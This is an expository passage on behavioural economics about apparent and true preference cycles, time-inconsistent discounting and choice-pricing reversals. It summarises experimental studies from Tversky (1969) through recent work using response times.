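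The example works because the healthy snack matters a great deal in the few cases where people want it. More generally, let p be the probability that a person will prefer the healthy snack on the day, g the amount by which they will then prefer it, and l the amount by which they will prefer the unhealthy snack otherwise. Planning to eat the healthy snack is consistent if

pg > (1 − p)l, or g/l > (1 − p)/p.

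With p = 0.2, the ratio g/l must be more than 4. With p = 0.01, it must be more than 99, which is high for a piece of fruit but logically possible. No ratio works only when p = 0. An analyst who sees only choices can tell which snack a person prefers in each state but not by how much, and so cannot rule out a large g.

Strack and Taubinsky prove a similar result for choices among many options when preferences at time 1 are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do today, and the person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. If the analyst knows the person's full ranking at time 0, the data rule out time consistency only if the person always reverses the ranking of some pair of options at time 1. Suppose a worker plans to do half of a job on Monday and half on Tuesday. An analyst could reject consistency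 if the worker always puts off some of Monday's half when Monday comes. Putting work off on average, or nine times out of ten, is not enough. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no experiment of this type whose data met the condition.

If the analyst sees only part of each ranking, the test has to look for a cycle. Take four options, numbered 1 to 4, and suppose the person prefers 1 to 3 and 4 to 2 at time 0, and always prefers 2 to 1 and 3 to 4 at time 1. No pair has visibly reversed, but

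2 ≻₁ 1 ≻₀ 3 ≻₁ 4 ≻₀ 2,

and no fixed set of utilities fits all four links. Like Ben's three choices spread over two days, this is only an apparent cycle, because its links come from different dates.

These results concern what an analyst can prove from choices alone, and one could fairly object that the states they require are far-fetched. In the snack experiment, by Read and colleagues' count, 23 of the 50 participants who were well fed at both choices switched to junk food and only one switched to fruit, so differences in hunger between the two choices can hardly explain all the switching. An analyst with independent reasons to limit how strong preferences can be may reject consistency on weaker data. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) takes roughly this approach, treating the utility functions as known and examining when information could explain the choices.

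But some evidence suggests that passing conditions matter a lot. If stable differences in time preference caused people's revisions, the same people should revise in the same way on different occasions. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food-delivery experiment by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger in which the correlation between people's revisions on two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences would explain between 4% and 11% of the variation in how people revised.

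Assumptions about learning also affect estimates of β, the extra factor that quasi-hyperbolic discounting applies to the value of everything after the present. In their 2022 draft, Strack and Taubinsky imagine a worker who plans to split effort evenly between two dates but, when the first date comes, does 45% of the work on average. Under the usual assumptions about what the worker learns and when, β is 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how fast effort becomes burdensome. Other assumptions fit the same data exactly but give values from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, an enormous future bias.

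### Asking for a price

An experimenter can get round the problem by measuring how strong the preferences are. In the snack example, suppose each unit of utility is worth a dollar, and the experimenter asks at both dates how much people would give up to get the snack they prefer. The money changes hands at some later date, so that nobody is trading a snack now against cash now. On the day, a person would give up $5 for the healthy snack with probability 0.2 and $1 for the unhealthy one with probability 0.8. The average value of getting the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one is therefore

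0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20.

A week ahead, a consistent person who doesn't yet know how they will feel on the day should offer 20 cents for the healthy snack. Someone who offers $1 values it more in advance than they do on average on the day, so the analyst can reject consistency. Both people would make the same choices between the snacks.

The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to people whether or not they are hungry, and that the analyst knows how its value changes with the amount (for small sums, it hardly changes). Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used the same approach in a 2019 experiment on work. They asked participants how much work they would do for pay that came later. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, people should demand, on average, 1/β times as much pay for work they must do at once as for the same work done later, and this identifies β.

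Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues found that asking people to price delayed rewards leads to different conclusions about their preferences than asking them to choose between the rewards. This is less of a problem here because the test compares one price with another. A consistent person who overstated both prices in the same proportion would still look consistent.

### Shortage of money

Most experiments on discounting use money, and people can need money more at some times than at others. Noor (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Standard Model*, shows what this does to the measurements. Let D(t) be a person's true discount factor for delay t, b₀ what they expect to consume today anyway, and bₜ what they expect to consume at t. For a small reward, the discount factor that an experimenter measures is approximately

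D(t) × u′(bₜ)/u′(b₀),

where u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more dollar. If Ben gets paid next week and a dollar will then be worth half as much to him as it is today, he will seem to discount next week's money by half even if he does not discount the future at all.

Noor applied this to a survey by the economist Richard Thaler. In the median answers, $15 now was as good as $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years, which implies annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Noor assumed no discounting and calculated how much people's monthly consumption would have to rise to produce these answers. Using one published estimate of how quickly marginal utility falls, Noor found that it would have to rise by 70 cents after a month and $1.40 after a year.

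The result depends heavily on that estimate. If marginal utility falls that quickly, a gain of $100 is worth only about 0.2% more than a gain of $50, which is hard to believe of anyone. With the lowest estimate in Noor's table, consumption would have to rise by about $90 after a month, $371 after a year and $571 after ten years. Noor acknowledges that other studies suggest still lower values, which would require drastic changes in consumption. Still, it is logically possible for a person who discounts exponentially to show a static reversal if they expect to be better off soon, and a dynamic reversal if they are too optimistic about how soon.

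Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, give direct evidence that need for money affects measured impatience. They recorded the weekly income and spending of 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali, and in three successive weeks asked the head of each household to choose between money that day and money a week later. People became more patient when money came in from sources they could not easily control, such as rent or the repayment of a loan. An extra $100 of this kind lowered measured impatience by 0.28 standard deviations. Measured impatience rose after an illness, a theft or damage to the house.

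Dean and Sautmann explain why such choices may reveal little about a person's discount factor. Suppose two people each earn 3 units in each of two periods, can borrow and save at no interest, and get utility ln c from consuming c. The first does not discount at all and consumes 3 in each period. The other values consumption in the second period half as much as in the first, so borrows 1 unit and consumes 4 and then 2. Both are now willing to swap a little money today for the same amount later, so an experimenter who offers them small payments will see identical choices. Dean and Sautmann conclude that a single reversal may be due to a financial shock, and that the absence of reversals does not show that someone is time consistent.

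Some of Halevy's students probably reversed because they were short of cash. Twenty-five of the 117 took every immediate $100 on the first list or on the last, as someone short of cash might. They included 18 of the 37 students who became less patient. Excluding these 25 raises the time-consistent share from 48% to 55%. But 15 of the 53 remaining stationary students were time inconsistent, so a shortage of cash does not explain all the inconsistency.

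The same problem arises outside the laboratory. Thaler also suggested that someone might prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that these choices need not involve a preference reversal if the value of an apple changes over time, so researchers must restrict how utility can change if they want to infer reversals from everyday choices. Patience could also vary. In the model of *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), a borrower's discount factor changes at random, which can produce the usual reversals without quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The reversals are stronger if borrowers overestimate their future patience.

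### Trouble with the arithmetic

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) tests whether people appear to discount hyperbolically because delayed payments are hard to value. If you aren't sure how much less $50 in a year is worth to you than $50 in a month, the values you give for the two may be too close together. You will then seem very impatient over a month and rather patient over a year, whatever your real discount function is.

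In one test, Enke and colleagues removed the delay. The 2023 version of their paper, *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes asking participants to value sums such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking takes off 4% and the payment is immediate. The right answer is $50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, whatever the participant's time preference. Participants took off too much when the sum shrank once or twice and too little when it shrank many times. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to their answers gave β = 0.85, which would count as good evidence of present bias in an ordinary experiment. People who made larger errors on these sums also tended to look more hyperbolic when they valued real delays (a correlation of 0.34). Enke and colleagues attribute about 85% of the decline in impatience over longer delays to errors of valuation.

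This explains the shape of the measured discount curve better than it explains Ben's choices. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments into the future by the same amount, people became more patient, as in other static tests. The effect did not appear in the shrinking task, was no stronger among people unsure of their answers, and did not grow when the researchers made the questions harder. So difficulty with the arithmetic does not seem to produce static reversals.

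It may, however, produce some circular choices that people make on a single day. People often discount more in total over two short intervals than over one interval as long as both combined. This pattern underlies the cycle of $100, $130 and $180 in Ok and Masatlioglu's model. Enke and colleagues found the same effect, equally strong, when people valued reduced payments that involved no delay.

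## Cycles that remain when time is held fixed

Ben's three choices among dated payments looked circular only because he made them on two different days. A preference shift can explain a circle in choices made within an hour only if the person's ranking changes from one minute to the next. Psychologists have looked for such circles since the 1950s, first in choices between gambles and later in choices between payments on different dates.

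### Tversky's gambles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) shows that a rule that seems sensible, called a lexicographic semiorder, can produce a true cycle. Suppose an employer cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer therefore chooses the candidate with the higher score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise chooses the more experienced one. Candidate X scores 120 and has six years' experience, Y scores 123 and has four, and Z scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z on experience, since each pair's scores differ by only 3 points, but prefers Z to X because Z scores 6 points higher.

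To find out whether people use such a rule, Tversky designed five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose by the prize when two gambles were neighbours in the table, and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.

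Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose from each of the ten pairs twenty times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering earlier answers. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed at least one cycle. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another explained that he chose the higher payoff when the gambles differed little and the higher probability when they differed a lot. When asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

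Tversky selected the participants for their circular choices, so the experiment cannot show how common cycles are, and he did not claim that it did. How often people chose in circles depended on the size of the differences between the gambles, as the rule implies. Among 36 other students, 13 met the selection criterion with these gambles. Only six met it when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight met it when he cut the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10 cents.

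### Majority cycles without a cyclic preference

Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it more than half the time. Write P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y. The condition he tested, weak stochastic transitivity, is

if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½.

The condition is meant to allow for error. If someone with a firm ranking makes mistakes less than half the time on every pair, their majority choices will follow the ranking in the long run.

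Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that the condition can fail even when every single choice follows a ranking. A student repeatedly offers an academic adviser a choice of two meeting places, and she always takes the nearer one. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre (A), on Wednesdays next to the library (B), and on Fridays across the street from the coffee shop (C). Her rankings on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over the term she takes A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. (The Condorcet paradox in voting is the same, with three voters in place of three days.)

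A different test allows for changing rankings. Any ranking of three options agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x. If a person's choices always follow some ranking, however often the ranking changes, then

1 ≤ P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2.

This is a form of the triangle inequality. The adviser's three probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she passes. But people with a single fixed ranking can fail this test if they make mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of someone who ranks x ≻ y ≻ z but mistakenly chooses the lower-ranked option 5% of the time between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z. The table compares the adviser and this person with the participant whose percentages appear above, using gambles a, c and e as x, y and z.

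| Who is choosing | P(x, y) | P(y, z) | P(z, x) | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser whose ranking changes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | Fails | Holds |
| Person with a fixed ranking who slips | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 2.15 | Holds | Fails |
| Tversky's participant | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 2.15 | Fails | Fails |

The participant fails both tests, but the evidence against the triangle inequality is weak. With twenty choices from each pair, the sum has a standard error of about 0.17, so an excess of 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

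Tversky's evidence against weak stochastic transitivity is also weaker than it first appeared. He had rejected the condition for five of the eight participants at the 5% level. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that his test statistic does not follow the distribution he assumed, and with the correct one only one violation remained significant. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider people whose rankings vary. Regenwetter's group applied the triangle inequalities to 107 data sets from other studies, in which the choices came from many different people. Twelve sets broke the inequalities, four of them significantly, which is about the number expected by chance.

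These results show that changing rankings could account for most of the data, but not that they do. Suppose a fifth of a group always chooses in the same circle, so their three probabilities add up to 3. Everyone else has an ordinary ranking, and their sums average 1.5. The sum for the whole group is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8, so the group passes the test despite its cyclic members. One person who follows a cyclic rule a fifth of the time could pass in the same way.

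There is also direct evidence against Tversky's rule as a general account of choice. Birnbaum (2010) tested the whole family of lexicographic semiorders and found that few people's choices fitted any of them. Other rules can also produce cycles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares accounts in which people weigh every attribute against the others with accounts in which they do not.

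### A cycle made of delays

Delay can produce a true cycle if the discount depends on the interval between two rewards. Suppose Carla can have $100 now, $120 in one year or $145 in two years. She multiplies the later of two payments by 0.8 if they are a year apart and by 0.75 if they are two years apart. She makes all her comparisons today.

| Carla compares | The later payment counts as | She prefers |
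|---|---|---|
| $100 now and $120 in one year | 0.8 × 120 = $96 | $100 |
| $120 in one year and $145 in two years | 0.8 × 145 = $116 | $120 |
| $145 in two years and $100 now | 0.75 × 145 = $108.75 | $145 |

So $100 ≻ $120 ≻ $145 ≻ $100, a cycle of the same kind as the one in Ok and Masatlioglu's model.

The cycle is possible because Carla discounts more over two separate years than over both together. Two steps of 0.8 make 0.64, which is less than 0.75. In general, let f be her factor for the first year, g her factor for the second and F her factor for both, and let the payments be x now, y in one year and z in two. She has this cycle if

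x > fy, y > gz and Fz > x.

Combining the three conditions gives fg < x/z < F. Here x/z is 100/145, or about 0.69, which lies between 0.64 and 0.75. With x and z fixed at these values, any middle payment between $116 and $125 completes the cycle.

Exponential and hyperbolic discounting leave no such gap. They discount each payment only by its distance from today, so the factor for both years together always equals the product of the factors for the single years (fg = F), and no choice of payments produces a cycle.

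Subadditive discounting is the name for Carla's pattern, in which a divided interval costs more than a whole one. Scholten and Read (2006), in *Discounting by Intervals*, discuss a formula for it that Read had proposed in 2001. The factor for two payments separated by an interval of length s is

F(s) = e^(−ks^θ), with θ between 0 and 1.

If θ = 1, the formula is exponential discounting. If θ is less than 1, the second year of an interval adds less discounting than the first. Carla's factors fit the formula with k at about 0.22 and θ at about 0.37.

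Scholten and Read reported that earlier experiments had consistently found this effect of dividing an interval. Their own experiments with short intervals found the opposite, superadditive discounting, in which people discount more over a whole interval than over its parts combined. That can produce a cycle in the other direction, where someone accepts each short wait but refuses the long one. They proposed a more general model in which the discount depends on how far the rewards are from today and how far they are from each other.

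If subadditive discounting comes partly from trouble with arithmetic, as Enke and colleagues' results with shrinking payments suggest, a cycle like Carla's might disappear once someone explained the arithmetic to her. Until then, her preferences among the three payments would still form a cycle.

### Comparing attributes

People may not discount at all in these choices. Rubinstein (2003), in *“Economics and Psychology”?*, suggests that many of them follow a three-stage procedure when they compare two dated payments:

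1. If one payment is both larger and earlier, they take it.
2. Otherwise, if the two payments are similar in one respect (amount or date) but not in the other, they decide by the respect in which they differ.
3. If neither stage settles the matter, they use some other criterion.

Carla could reach her cycle this way. Suppose a year's wait is never negligible to her, and $100 seems similar to $120, and $120 to $145, but not $100 to $145. When she chooses between $100 and $120, or between $120 and $145, she ignores the amounts and takes the earlier payment. She has to go on to the third stage to choose between $100 now and $145 in two years, and there she may well decide that the extra $45 is worth the wait. Rubinstein noted that the procedure may conflict with transitivity.

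He tested the idea on students in autumn 2002. One group chose between $467.00 in June 2004 and $607.07 a year later, and 55% preferred to wait. Another group chose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 on 17 June, and 54% refused to wait the extra day. Under exponential or hyperbolic discounting, someone who refuses 39 cents for waiting that day should refuse the same amount for any earlier day, because discounting is at least as steep nearer the present. Over 365 days, the refused amounts add up to $142.35, more than the $140.07 that the first group would gain by waiting a year. So someone who discounts in either way and refuses to wait the day should also refuse to wait the year.

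Different students answered the two questions, so the percentages imply only that at least about 9% would have given both answers. The experiment is evidence against these forms of discounting, but it does not show a complete cycle, because nobody made the other 364 one-day choices.

In another of Rubinstein's experiments, the same students answered two questions two weeks apart. First they imagined buying a stereo system due for delivery in 60 days and decided whether to wait one more day for a $2 discount. Later they imagined one due the next day and decided whether to wait 60 days for a $120 discount. Twenty students refused the $2 but accepted the $120, a pattern that hyperbolic discounting rules out. Ten did the reverse. This result fits the idea that people dismiss $2 as trivial on a purchase of nearly $1,000, though the difference between twenty and ten is modest.

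Scholten and Read (2010), in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, replace the sharp line between similar and dissimilar with a gradual comparison. In their tradeoff model, a person weighs how much more they would get against how much longer they would wait. Suppose, for simplicity, that Carla counts each extra dollar as one point in favour of waiting, and counts a one-year wait as 30 points against and a two-year wait as 40. She won't wait one year for an extra $20 or $25, but she will wait two years for an extra $45. She again has the cycle, although she never gives any payment a value of its own.

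They gave 196 people two choices that separate this account from ordinary discounting. Between $100 in 19 months and $118 in 22 months, 60% took the $100. Between $100 in 16 months and $136 in 22 months, only 38% did. Now take someone who discounts hyperbolically and for whom each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. If they prefer the $100 in the first choice, then they should also prefer

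- $100 in 16 months to $118 in 19 months, because the same three-month wait is nearer the present
- $118 in 19 months to $136 in 22 months, because the same $18 is worth less on top of a larger sum.

By transitivity they should prefer $100 in 16 months to $136 in 22 months. About 28% of the participants switched to the larger payment instead.

Scholten and Read also found that the amount of money at stake can affect whether people discount more over an interval when it is whole or when it is divided into parts. A discount that depends only on dates cannot explain this, so they gave up their own interval model.

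### Circular choices between dated payments

The clearest example of a cycle like Carla's comes from an experiment by Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*. They used four payments in Dutch guilders: 7 in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. In the most common cycle, people chose the earlier payment from each neighbouring pair but preferred 10 guilders in seven weeks to 7 guilders in one. Roelofsma and Read concluded that people with circular choices were using a version of Tversky's rule, choosing the larger payment when the amounts differed enough and the earlier one otherwise. People with consistent choices seemed either to always take the earlier payment or to apply a steady discount rate.

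Later work with repeated choices found much less intransitivity. *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference* (Scholten, 2017) responds to a study in which Dai used Bayesian statistics to test whether individuals' repeated choices between dated payments were transitive. Dai checked three conditions, each of which applies when a person chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z), the probability of choosing x over z, to be at least one half. The moderate condition requires it to be at least as large as the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z), and the strong condition at least as large as the larger. Violations of all three were rare.

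Scholten correctly replied that the tradeoff model allows cycles but does not require them, so a shortage of circular choices does not count against it. If Carla subtracted 60 points for a two-year wait instead of 40, she would make the same kind of comparison and have no cycle. But because the model allows both results, neither gives it much support. Scholten bases his case for the model on the range of other choice patterns it explains. He also acknowledges that in earlier applications of the model to intransitive choices, people had made each choice only once, and their answers were often pooled. Such data make it hard to tell a cyclic preference from error.

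In *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice*, Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2018) reached a result similar to Dai's. They compared 20 probabilistic models with the repeated choices of 61 people, each of whom faced six sets of dated payments. In some models, inconsistent choices came from errors, and in others they came from changing rankings. No single model fit everyone, but they found no systematic violations of transitivity. Some people do seem to show cycles like Carla's, but such cycles do not appear to be usual in choices between dated payments.

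### Evidence from response times

Counting choices cannot fully separate a cyclic preference from error, since a suitable pattern of mistakes can violate either of the tests described above. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use the time each choice takes. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference and make more mistakes when they are close to indifferent, so mistakes tend to be slow. If circular choices were only mistakes, at least some of the choices in a circle should be slow.

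To make this precise, let S be the strength of someone's preference for x over y at the moment of choice. S varies around an average v, and the variation itself averages zero. The person takes x if S is positive and y if it is negative, and decides faster the further S is from zero. The choices that beat a given deadline are then those in which S is above some level c or below −c. Suppose that, whatever the deadline, x wins at least as many of these fast choices as y. Then

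P(S > c) ≥ P(S < −c) for every c > 0.

The average of S is the integral of P(S > c) − P(S < −c) over all positive c, so v cannot be negative. If x wins strictly more often for some deadlines, v is positive, and the person prefers x on average.

The argument also deals with rankings that change. Let a person's utilities vary from one choice to the next, and let U(x) be the average utility of x. The average strength of preference for x over y is U(x) − U(y). Around a circle of three options these averages are

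[U(x) − U(y)] + [U(y) − U(z)] + [U(z) − U(x)] = 0,

so they cannot all be positive. The adviser with three classrooms produces a majority cycle, but if her decisions are faster when the difference in distance is larger, she cannot pass the response-time test for all three pairs.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing data sets in which people had chosen repeatedly between lotteries with a single prize. One participant chose among a 35% chance of $450, a 38% chance of $425 and a 41% chance of $400, in play money that converted at $100 to €1. The participant chose the $400 lottery over the $425 lottery 65% of the time, the $425 lottery over the $450 lottery 90% of the time, and the $450 lottery over the $400 lottery 60% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, and the response times supported all three. Another participant's majority choices also formed a cycle,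 at 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times did not support the third preference, so the researchers left that case undecided.

The first participant's cycle runs the opposite way from Tversky's. This person twice gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the better chance to get the money back. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that cycles most often came from small trades like these, which people reverse when they see the total.

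In each experiment, the researchers examined every closed loop of options and counted how many contained a majority cycle for each participant. They then repeated the count using only the loops in which response times revealed the preference for every pair.

| Data set | Majority cycles, as a share of all loops | Confirmed cycles, as a share of loops with every preference revealed |
|---|---|---|
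| 60 people, 960 choices each | 20.77% | 19.24% |
| 30 people, 200 choices each | 15.42% | 13.83% |

The rates in the last column are not much lower than those beside them, as we would expect if error had caused most of the majority cycles. But the method could reveal every preference in only about 21% of loops in the larger data set and 54% in the smaller. It confirmed about a fifth of the majority cycles in the larger set and two-fifths in the smaller, and the rest may be true cycles or errors.

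These rates do not measure the share of people who have cyclic preferences or the share of their choices that go wrong. Regenwetter and colleagues show that a count of cycles can be misleading. Suppose someone ranks the numbers from 0 to 101, highest first, but makes one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one circular triple, while preferring 0 to 101 creates a hundred.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their result as conclusive because, under their assumptions about noise and speed, no transitive model of noisy choice can produce a confirmed cycle. Those assumptions could fail for someone who reads the prize first and sometimes picks the larger one before looking at the odds, since those fast choices would not reflect a strong preference. The proof also concerns a person's true choice probabilities and response times, which the data only estimate. In the smaller data set, 60% means twelve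 choices out of twenty. Still, the method rules out far more than the earlier tests did, and shifting preferences alone do not seem to explain these results.

### Gambles made to measure

In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (2015), Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo suggested earlier experiments might have missed cycles because they gave everyone the same options. They tailored gambles to each of their 54 participants, mostly to test regret theory, in which people choose partly to avoid finding out that the other option would have paid more.

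They first found a series of sums of money that were equally spaced in utility for that person. These sums, labelled steps 0 to 5 here, averaged about €20, €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90. They then built gambles such as the following, in which each of three events had a probability of one third.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 4 | Step 4 | Step 2 |
| B | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 3 |
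| C | Step 3 | Step 3 | Step 4 |

A is two steps better than B in one event and one step worse in each of the other two. The same is true of B compared with C, and of C compared with A. Someone who only adds up utilities is indifferent among all three. Someone who feels one large regret more keenly than two small ones of the same total size should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers measured how strongly regret affected each participant and found that most were of this second kind.

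But few of the participants made circular choices. Across fourteen such triples, the share who did ranged from 6% to 20% and averaged about 10%. Simulated participants who followed regret theory and made random errors produced cycles more than 25% of the time, and about 50% of the time under the more realistic settings. Cycles in the direction that regret theory predicts were no more common than cycles in the opposite direction.

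Error alone could account for the observed cycles. When Baillon and colleagues repeated some of these choices, people gave the same answer 73% of the time. If a person has a firm ranking but chooses against it by mistake with probability e, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 27% here. The probability that error produces a cycle is e(1 − e), half of that, or about 13.5%. The observed rate of cycles was slightly lower on average.

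This result does not contradict the confirmed cycles of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. The 6% to 20% is a share of people for each triple, while the 19.24% and 13.83% are average shares of loops within a person, so their similar size means little. The options also differed. The single-prize lotteries varied only in prize and chance, and by small steps, which makes it easy to accept a series of small trades without noticing the total. Baillon and colleagues varied three payoffs at once and looked for cycles due to large differences. Their results count against regret as a common source of cycles, but are much weaker evidence about cycles that arise when people ignore or misjudge small differences. Both data sets with response times consist of lotteries, so they cannot show how often a cycle between dated payments, like Carla's, would pass the same test.

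## Reversals between choosing and pricing

The cycles in the last section came from choices alone. In another circular pattern, called a choice-pricing reversal, someone chooses one of two options but sets a higher price on the other. Psychologists first studied these reversals with gambles and later with delayed payments, where the explanation may be different.

### The P-bet and the $-bet

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

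- The P-bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $-bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The P-bet gives a high chance of winning a small amount, and the $-bet gives a low chance of winning a large amount, but their average winnings are almost the same ($3.95 and $3.94). Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that people choose mainly by the chance of winning but set prices mainly by the amount they could win. If so, many people should choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet, which is called a predicted reversal. Choosing the $-bet but putting a higher price on the P-bet is called an unpredicted reversal.

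In the first experiment, participants chose one bet from each pair, spent about an hour on other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the second, participants named the highest price they would pay for each bet instead. Nobody played the bets in these two experiments. In the third, 14 men played for real money. They went through the pairs three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the last answers counted. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the stated price, the participant sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, he played it.

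| Experiment | Participants analysed | Price | Predicted reversals, as a share of P-bet choices | Unpredicted reversals, as a share of $-bet choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real | 56% | 11% |

Indifference does not explain the result. Participants in the first experiment rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their ratings were as high for choices they later reversed as for the others.

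Random error does not explain it either. Suppose a participant truly prefers the P-bet with probability p, and the same ranking governs both tasks. Let r be the probability of a mistake in choosing. The share of choices that go to the P-bet is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = ½ + ½(2p − 1)(1 − 2r).

The share of pairs in which the P-bet gets the higher price has the same form, with s, the probability of a mistake in pricing, in place of r. If people make mistakes less than half the time in both tasks, the two shares must fall on the same side of one half. In the three experiments, participants chose the P-bet 51%, 53% and 57% of the time but priced it higher only 12%, 39% and 30% of the time. The choice shares are close enough to one half that p might be exactly one half, but then the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether they were equally common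 and rejected that hypothesis in every experiment.

The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate the reversals, or at least make them much rarer. But Collins and James (2015) recount that the effect persisted despite these changes, and that real stakes, if anything, made it stronger.

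Predicted reversals could also occur if people's preferences shifted from P-bets to $-bets between choosing and pricing. Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues (2016) provide evidence against this in *Preference Reversals*. They asked 141 students to price bets both before and after choosing between them. If the students' preferences had been shifting towards $-bets, comparing their choices with their earlier prices would have shown mostly unpredicted reversals. But predicted reversals were more common than unpredicted ones with both sets of prices.

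### From a reversal to a cycle

Suppose Dora chooses the P-bet above over the $-bet, but would sell the P-bet for $3.90 and the $-bet for no less than $6. Take any sure sum between the two prices, such as $5. If her prices mean what they are supposed to mean, she would rather have the $-bet than $5, and would rather have $5 than the P-bet. Adding her choice between the bets gives

$-bet ≻ $5 ≻ P-bet ≻ $-bet.

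Dora has made only the last of these three choices. We infer the other two preferences from her prices by assuming that pricing and choosing reveal the same ranking. Psychologists call this assumption procedure invariance. If it is false, the cycle is only apparent, and Dora could refuse one of the trades that a trader was counting on.

A true cycle is also possible. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) point out in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that someone who really had these three preferences would produce a reversal by pricing both bets honestly. Regret theory allows such preferences for some pairs of bets. We therefore cannot tell from a reversal alone whether Dora's preferences form a cycle or her prices misstate them.

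### Adding a sure sum

In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman published a test that separates these explanations. They had people choose between each bet and a sure sum, X, fixed beforehand. For this purpose they used only reversals in which X fell between the person's two prices. If X is $5 for Dora, her two choices between a bet and the $5 can come out in four ways.

| $-bet or $5? | P-bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
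|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $5 | Her choices form a cycle |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the $-bet |
| $-bet | P-bet | She underpriced the P-bet |
| $5 | P-bet | She did both |

In the second row, for example, Dora priced the $-bet at $6 but gives it up for $5. All three of her choices fit the ranking $5 ≻ P-bet ≻ $-bet, and only her price for the $-bet conflicts with it.

Tversky and colleagues attributed nearly two-thirds of preference reversals to overpricing of the $-bet and a smaller but substantial part to underpricing of the P-bet. Cycles accounted for no more than 10% of the reversals.

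Loomes and Pogrebna object first to the payment scheme. Participants who played for money had a 50% chance of playing the bet they had chosen from a pair and a 50% chance of playing the one they had priced higher. Only the order of the prices affected their pay, so they had no reason to get the amounts right, which makes it risky to call a price too high or too low. This problem doesn't affect the count of cycles, since a cycle consists of three actual choices. Loomes and Pogrebna's second objection is that a test with a few preset sums can undercount cycles, because a person's choices may form a cycle only for some sums.

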